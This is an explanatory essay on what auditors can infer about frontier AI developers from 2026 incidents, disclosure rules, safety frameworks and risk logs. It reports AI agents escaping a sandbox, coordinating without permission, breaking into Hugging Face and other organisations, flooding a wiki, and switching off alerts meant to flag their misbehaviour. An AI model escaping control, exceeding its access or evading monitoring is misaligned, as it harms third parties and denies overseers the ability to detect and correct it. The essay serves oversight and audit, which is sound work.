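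METR's investigators knew that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI models, including one involved in the attack, to read the transcripts.

METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these would establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months. The question about training matters because OpenAI's own review found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one of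 the runs that produced the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded this.

### How the incidents came to light

OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its own systems, which it says played no part in the break-in. While investigating, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and made the connection. If those agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, it might have taken the company much longer to realise that it was responsible.

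SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki. The posts were conspicuous because the wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. A few dozen posts on a busy site would have been much harder to spot. The day after the researchers published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

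OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Nine days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported intrusions by its own models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the earliest to April. The timing suggests that Anthropic reviewed its old tests after learning of OpenAI's incident. A reader comparing the two companies' public records on 25 July would have wrongly concluded that only OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations.

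Ranking developers by later counts is not much safer. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports an OpenAI spokesperson's objection that California was singling the company out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. Financiarul's Romanian article *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* relays Fortune's count of more than 100 incidents in which leading developers' agents escaped and attacked outside organisations. California's figure of more than 80 does not establish that OpenAI accounts for most of that total, because the two counts may use different definitions. OpenAI has also searched millions of its models' runs and answered a subpoena, both of which tend to bring more incidents to light.

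A developer may report no incidents because it failed to detect them. Suppose two developers each have ten escapes in a year. One reviews its agents' activity thoroughly and has an 80% chance of detecting each escape, while the other waits for obvious alarms and has a 5% chance. If both publish everything they find, the first will report eight escapes on average, and the second has a 60% chance of reporting none. A developer that has reported no incidents therefore doesn't belong in a comparison group until someone has searched its records in the same way as those of the developers that reported some.

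Detection also depends on what agents do after escaping. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz discusses earlier escapes in which models mostly left a sandbox to report that they had finished a task, and notes that models might also escape for other reasons without anyone finding out. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened and switched off alerts in an internal system for detecting misbehaviour. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that the company had no satisfying explanation and was assessing whether its models had a broader tendency to avoid monitoring. If they do, the known incidents will underrepresent cases in which agents hid what they were doing.

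Better monitoring should reduce this problem, but the evidence for OpenAI's new system is still limited. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how the company tested the system by replaying the July activity. The system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had built the system knowing about that attack, and replaying one attack cannot show how many false alarms it raises. If it raised hundreds a week, staff might dismiss a real alert, as they did on 27 June. A new incident in September is a better test. A model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

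### How disclosure rules shape the sample

On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary process for reporting misalignment and published reports on six incidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed the behaviour in the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest incident to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four months to notice that incident.

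Under the new process, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

| Track | Time until publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer |

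These deadlines affect which cases the public sees first. Suppose OpenAI finds one minor case and one third-party case every week, and the third-party cases take six months to publish. After six months, it will have published about 23 minor cases and hardly any third-party cases. Someone who studied the published cases then would conclude that agents rarely harm third parties, even though half the cases found had involved them. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, which would reduce the distortion. But security and legal obligations can also delay publication, and waiting is often justified, for example to give a supplier time to fix a flaw.

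The new process also makes it harder to compare numbers over time. OpenAI says it will favour transparency even when it is unsure whether an incident matters, so it will probably publish milder cases than before. A rise in reported incidents after September could therefore come from the policy, better monitoring or worse behaviour by the models. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to know how many runs OpenAI examined, how many cases employees flagged and how many it published.

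California says in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it described to investigators. Anyone relying on public reports would therefore have counted only about a third of them. The gap does not prove that OpenAI was hiding the rest, since some may have been minor or still under investigation.

A developer that searches hard for incidents and publishes them readily will also tend to look more dangerous than one that does neither, as long as each developer sets its own disclosure rules. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards exists.

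### Limited harm

The known harm from the Hugging Face break-in was small compared with the catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks cover. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua. Nobody has linked the break-in to deaths, and the damage was far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

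Luck helped limit the damage, so the break-in resembles a near miss, although Hugging Face did suffer an intrusion. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Activity on the message board had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. The agents also had the narrow goal of passing a test. Agents with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done far more damage.

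These incidents show that agents can escape from a leading developer's sandbox, cooperate without permission and break into another company before the developer notices. They are much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. If none of 80 independent and similar escapes led to one, the chance per escape could still be as high as 3.7% (the 95% upper confidence limit) or thousands of times lower. Future escapes may not be similar, because they will involve more capable models and different safeguards.

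## What auditors of frontier AI developers can infer

Developers publish their frontier safety frameworks, but these give an auditor much less information than a hospital's risk register does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the frameworks of twelve developers. Nine of the twelve tracked between two and four broad kinds of danger, such as cyberattacks or help with making biological weapons. None published the probability or severity of any scenario.

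Broad categories make it hard to tell whether a risk was missed, as a hospital's entry for "flooding" would. Even Meta's more specific framework has this problem. One of its scenarios is a fully automated break-in at a large company whose systems are patched and well defended, and it is unclear whether that includes a break-in at a company that had left one server unpatched.

### What there is to audit

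An auditor with inside access can look well beyond the published framework. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three levels.

| Level | What the auditor examines | How long the findings last |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards block harmful requests | A short time, because models change and people find new ways around safeguards |
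| Systems | Access controls, activity logs, monitoring and incident response | Longer |
| Governance | Who approves releases, how concerns reach senior staff, and who can overrule whom | Longest |

Outside checks have mostly involved testing models and certifying security. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone independently checks company-wide governance or whether developers follow their own frameworks. The known failures before the Hugging Face break-in were mostly in systems and governance. The sandbox leaked, and the leaders responsible for incidents had not heard about the agents' message board. Even a perfect test of the models' hacking ability would not have revealed either problem.

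To find out why a risk is missing, an auditor has to look at governance to learn who proposed the risk, who rejected it and why. Internal auditors are well placed to ask, but seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving them.

### Who has to audit

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* explains that the requirement begins on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each year, these developers must hire an independent auditor to report whether they have substantially complied with the law and to explain any deviation. They must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation.

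California and New York require frameworks and incident reports but not outside audits. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code requires them to make someone responsible for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board, but lets them choose who does the checking. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that six companies have also promised President Trump that they will "self-police", but that promise does not legally require them to hire an auditor.

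A developer could pass an Illinois audit while ignoring a serious danger, because the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. To qualify, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A manipulation campaign that changed the result of an election would probably not qualify.

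The law covers only risks that are "foreseeable and material". Before an incident, auditors apply this test by looking ahead, but afterwards they must judge whether the incident was foreseeable, and hindsight bias distorts that judgement. An audit report from the previous year would be a useful check on it. Developers must keep these reports for the life of the model plus five years.

During debate on Illinois's AI accountability bill, the industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because capable auditors without a shared standard can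 still disagree about the same developer.

### How the published frameworks score

People who rate frameworks already disagree in this way. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the written commitments in each framework, whereas other raters also count things like published safety research.

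The method uses 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% if it addresses it partially, 50% if moderately and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored risk identification, and others then reviewed the scores for consistency.

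The median score for risk identification was 16%, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere, Naver and Microsoft to 32% for OpenAI. All twelve developers scored 10% or less for having a process to find new kinds of risk. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left certain risks out. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 47% in this area.

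The scores are a careful description of documents, but some are out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework they cover. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall, although it discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score.

The criteria come from a proposal by Campos and colleagues that adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and many of them have broad support among experts. These are good reasons to take them seriously, but not evidence that developers who meet the criteria have fewer disasters. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria "aspirational" and treat the link between better frameworks and lower risk as an assumption. They also score whether a framework describes a process, without checking whether the process works.

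The incidents of 2026 can neither confirm nor refute the ratings, because they cover only twelve developers, which search for incidents with different degrees of effort. OpenAI scored highest on risk identification and had the best-known break-in, but this hardly suggests that better frameworks cause break-ins. If Cohere's agents had attacked Hugging Face instead, many people would have cited Cohere's 7% rating as a warning sign, on equally weak evidence.

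### Risks that developers leave out

Developers sometimes remove a risk they used to track. In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Andrew Maynard traces how OpenAI handled the risk of persuasion. The first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, graded models from low to critical on their power to change people's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category because it did not fit a new definition of severe harm, and said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies. In May 2026 much of the category returned as "harmful manipulation", in a document OpenAI wrote in response to Californian and European law.

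Suppose a manipulation scandal had broken in January 2026. Investigators would have found that OpenAI had listed the danger and then deleted it, which sounds worse than never having thought of it. But OpenAI had published its reason, so anyone could have judged the deletion in April 2025, without knowing what came later, by asking whether usage policies were likely to control persuasion as well as published thresholds and tests.

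Maynard calls neglected risks of this kind "orphan risks". He identifies four filters, based on documents from four companies, that determine which risks remain in frameworks developers write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. The effects of these filters would be hard to separate using documents alone, since a risk that nobody can measure is usually hard to audit too. Still, auditors can use the filters to decide where to look, because a developer's own list is most likely to omit risks that are difficult to measure. Maynard built the paper on a draft by Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which is one of the four companies he compares.

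Some gaps are not a particular developer's fault. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems that persist because scientists have not agreed on a method from those that persist because developers have not applied an accepted one. They also identify places where AI safety practice conflicts with established risk management. An auditor can fairly criticise a developer for neglecting an accepted method. If no such method exists, she can report the gap, but it is weak evidence of how well the developer is run.

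Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, but also that frameworks for anticipating misuse are immature. A developer with no list deserves criticism, but one whose list missed an unusual scenario may have done as well as anyone could. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that an area may have few known problems only because people have not explored it enough. A risk register may likewise have few entries because people have not looked hard enough for risks.

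### Which lessons hold up

The lessons that auditors draw from missed disasters need different kinds of evidence.

| Lesson | Can disasters alone support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A formal process can omit a danger that staff knew about | Yes | One well-documented case is enough |
| A certain gap in the register predicts disaster | Only with a comparison group | Developers that had no disaster may have the same gap |
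| A developer that omitted the risk was negligent | No | The omission does not show what people knew or what it would have cost to act |

OpenAI's message board is an example of the first lesson, because responders knew about it before the break-in and the leaders handling incidents did not. We can't tell from one case how often concerns get lost, but an auditor can test this at any developer before anything goes wrong. She could pick 30 written concerns at random from the past year and trace whether each one reached the people who decide what to list in the risk register. If 12 did not, she has found a fault, whether or not a disaster follows. If all 30 did, up to about 10% of the year's written concerns could still have been lost, at the 95% confidence level.

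The lack of a process for finding new kinds of risk illustrates the second lesson. None of the twelve developers' frameworks describes such a process. If a disaster of a new kind struck one of these developers, an inquiry would find the gap and probably blame it. But because all twelve share the gap, its likelihood ratio is about 1, and an auditor cannot use it to judge which developer is in most danger. Such a process may still be valuable, but nobody can find out until some developers adopt one.

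Showing negligence requires a different kind of evidence. Suppose a developer's risk committee estimates a 0.5% chance per year that a test agent will pay a freelancer to get it past an identity check, with a loss of $1 million if it does. Requiring a person to approve every payment would cost $40,000 a year and halve the expected loss, which saves 0.005 × $1 million × 0.5, or $2,500 a year. The committee leaves the risk off its register, and six months later a test agent pays a freelancer to get it past an identity check.

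The precaution would have been worth its cost only if the event's probability had been above 8% a year. To call the decision negligent, a reviewer has to show that the information available at the time supported an estimate that high, or that the committee badly underestimated the loss. The event's occurrence doesn't show either of these. A developer can also be negligent about a risk it did list, if the entry was on the register for two years and nobody acted on it.

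### Borrowing from nuclear power and aviation

Many of the lessons come from older industries. David Robinson argued for borrowing from them in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, after leaving OpenAI. He had overseen safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

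Robinson argues that OpenAI relies on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear, which "guarantees periodic failures". Each failure does more harm as models become more capable, and the harm from losing control of a model could be irreversible. He therefore wants "something much closer to perfection the first time", as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. Since AI companies do not know how to work this way, he thinks they should learn from people who run nuclear power stations and busy airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

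Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* presents Robinson's warning as a call for regulation. But People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes Robinson as wanting to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws", to the companies' culture. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

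The nuclear and aviation industries learned from disasters that killed thousands of people, as Tom's Hardware points out. AI developers can copy the resulting procedures, but these were tested by trial and error on reactors and aircraft, not on AI agents. Robinson could fairly reply that developers should borrow procedures precisely to avoid repeating other people's accidents. That reply is strongest for lessons about people, such as how a night shift hands over a problem to the day shift, because people make similar mistakes in any industry.

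It is weaker for lessons about technology, including the layers of protection that Robinson recommends. Suppose a system has three safeguards, each of which fails on 1% of occasions. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million occasions. But if a shared weakness disables all three once in every 1,000 occasions, they fail together about 1,000 times as often. Nuclear engineers also worry about shared weaknesses, but AI agents, unlike pumps, can search for them. OpenAI's agents did so and found a flaw in a package service that many separate test runs depended on.

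Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so they can measure whether a new procedure reduces accidents. AI developers have far fewer comparable cases, and they change their models every few months. A procedure borrowed from aviation could be useless for years before anyone had enough data to notice.

The choice of industries also creates a selection problem. People recommend nuclear power and aviation as models because both now have good safety records, which is like studying only successful companies. Offshore drilling also had formal design reviews, and they did not prevent the Macondo blowout.

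*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that draws lessons for domestic AI safety rules from nuclear power and other high-risk sectors, and describes this work as "quite optimistic" that regulators can build on proven frameworks. These frameworks are proven for reactors and aircraft, but evidence is still needed on whether they work for AI.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI developers with the organisations behind the Challenger space shuttle, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Normalisation of deviance means that people gradually accept departures from safe practice because nothing bad has followed. The paper cites safety researchers leaving and safety policies being repeatedly revised as possible signs, but concedes that "consistency is not proof", since an organisation that is learning may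 show the same signs.

The paper also acknowledges that the developers employ large safety teams and know more about such dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. How much this helps depends on whether the teams can change decisions. Robinson, who was on one of those teams, concluded that he could not bring about the change he wanted from inside.

An auditor can use older industries as a source of questions. If airlines require a second person to check a critical setting, she can ask who checks a developer's sandbox settings. But she needs separate evidence before she reports that a developer without such a check is more likely to have a disaster.

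### Gathering evidence before the outcome is known

The simplest protection against hindsight bias is to preserve evidence before anyone knows what will happen. A developer could deposit its risk register, committee minutes and staff concerns with an outside party every three months. After an incident, reviewers would work from the last deposit made before it, so nobody could add or remove documents.

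Published frameworks already provide part of such a file, because outsiders archive each version. But Stelling and colleagues found that developers had weakened some commitments without clear justification, and without a change log, readers could not easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment. Illinois will require large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks.

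The file needs to include warnings that no disaster followed. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to get past safeguards and evade monitoring. With that many on record, investigators will be able to find one that resembles almost any later disaster.

Auditors could test whether a warning stood out by mixing it with 50 others chosen at random from the same three months and asking reviewers to rank all 51 by urgency, without telling them which one preceded the disaster. If the reviewers place it third, this gives some support to the criticism that staff should have acted, since a random ranking would put it in the top three only about 6% of the time. If they place it 26th, it probably looked ordinary when it arrived.

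The test works only if the reviewers do not recognise the case. For an incident as well known as the Hugging Face break-in, an audit firm could remove the names and use engineers from another industry, who might misjudge the technical evidence.

Annual audits avoid hindsight bias because an auditor who signs a report in March cannot know about a break-in in July. If her report called the monitoring adequate and the monitoring then failed, later reviewers can compare the incident with what a competent outsider thought beforehand. They should also check whether auditors wrote the same about developers that had no incident that year.

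### Comparing a developer with its peers

Developers' internal risk registers would make a better comparison than their frameworks, but only the frameworks are public. A regulator could collect the registers in confidence from every large developer and tell each auditor how many of the others had listed a given risk. Suppose the audited developer had not listed the theft of an unreleased model, but nine of its eleven peers had. The auditor should ask why. A good explanation might be that the developer had no unreleased model worth stealing.

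If none of the peers had listed the risk either, the whole industry may share a blind spot, as fuel depot operators did before Buncefield. Stelling and colleagues note that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to fall everywhere at once. The auditor should therefore keep the comparison with peers separate from her own judgement of whether the risk is worth listing.

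Comparing developers' risk registers also can't show which gaps predict disasters, because there are too few developers. Suppose six of twelve developers omitted a risk, and three of those six, but none of the others, had the corresponding disaster. Even if the omission made no difference, all three disasters would fall among those six about 9% of the time.

### Keeping a log of rejected risks

A log of rejected risks would let auditors see decisions that an ordinary register does not record. Each entry needs a date, a description specific enough to recognise the risk later, estimates of its probability and the loss it would cause, and the reason for leaving it off the register.

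| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 12 January 2028 |
| Scenario | A test agent pays a freelancer to get it past an identity check |
| Probability | 0.5% a year |
| Loss if it happens | $1 million |
| Reason for rejection | Approving every payment would cost $40,000 a year and save about $2,500 |
| Reconsider if | An agent makes any unauthorised payment |

An auditor can check this entry immediately by asking where the 0.5% came from, whether approvals cost that much, and whether an agent has made an unauthorised payment since January. After an incident, she can use the entry to judge the committee by its reasoning rather than by the outcome.

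An auditor can also test the probabilities in a log if it has enough entries. Suppose the log contains 200 independent scenarios, each with an estimated probability of 0.5% a year. Over two years, the expected number of occurrences is 200 × 0.005 × 2, or two. The table shows how likely various totals would be if the estimates were right, and if the true probabilities were three times as high.

| Occurrences in two years | Chance if each scenario has a probability of 0.5% a year | Chance if each has a probability of 1.5% a year |
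|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 59% | 98% |
| Five or more | 5% | 72% |
| Seven or more | About 0.5% | 39% |

Two occurrences are therefore no reason to doubt the committee, even though each would produce a damaging headline about a danger the developer had considered and dismissed. Seven would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low, but an auditor who waited for seven would miss a threefold underestimate more than half the time. An auditor who used a threshold of five would catch it 72% of the time, but would wrongly accuse about one accurate committee in twenty.

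A committee could cheat by padding the log. If it added 800 practically impossible scenarios and also gave each a probability of 0.5%, the expected number of occurrences would rise from two to six, and seven actual occurrences would look consistent with the estimates. The auditor should check a random sample of entries for scenarios that nobody could have taken seriously. Developers may also be reluctant to keep a log, because a written rejection could be used against them in court. Regulators could reduce that fear by treating a missing log as a worse failing than a reasonable estimate that turned out badly.

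The arithmetic depends on the scenarios being independent, and at a frontier AI developer many of them will not be. An agent that escapes from its sandbox might steal credentials, attack a supplier and publish private data in the same week. Suppose the 200 scenarios fall into 20 groups of ten, and everything in a group happens together or not at all. The expected number of occurrences is still two, but there is now an 82% chance of none and an 18% chance of ten or more. Seven or more occurrences are about 40 times as likely as they would be if the scenarios were independent, even though the estimate for each scenario is correct.

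A clean record also becomes less informative. If the scenarios are independent, two years without any occurrence are 57 times as likely when the estimates are right as when they are three times too low. With the 20 groups, such a record is only 1.5 times as likely. The auditor could count each group as a single event. That would make the calculation valid again, but she would need 20 years to expect two events. She would also have to work out which scenarios share a cause, which the committee may not have known.

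No log can validate the estimates for catastrophes that have never happened. Suppose a log includes ten such catastrophes, each with an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. If the estimates are right, there is a 99.8% chance that none of them occurs in two years. If the true probability of each is 1 in 100 a year, that chance is still 82%, so two years without a catastrophe barely help an auditor choose between estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

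Accuracy on smaller risks doesn't show that a committee's estimates of catastrophic risks are accurate. A committee sees sandbox escapes often enough to correct its estimates of them, but gets no such feedback on an engineered pandemic. Testing both kinds of estimate together can hide an error in the catastrophic ones. If ten of the 200 scenarios were catastrophes with a true probability of 2% a year instead of the estimated 0.5%, the expected number of occurrences would rise only from 2.0 to 2.3.

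For those entries, the auditor has to examine the reasoning behind the number. A figure of 1 in 10,000 may come from multiplying the probabilities of several steps, such as an agent escaping, staff failing to notice and the agent then obtaining something dangerous. She can check whether the developer has measured how often agents escape and how quickly staff notice, and whether it has wrongly treated the steps as independent. If the probability of the last step is a guess, she should say so in her report, however many years the developer has gone without an incident.
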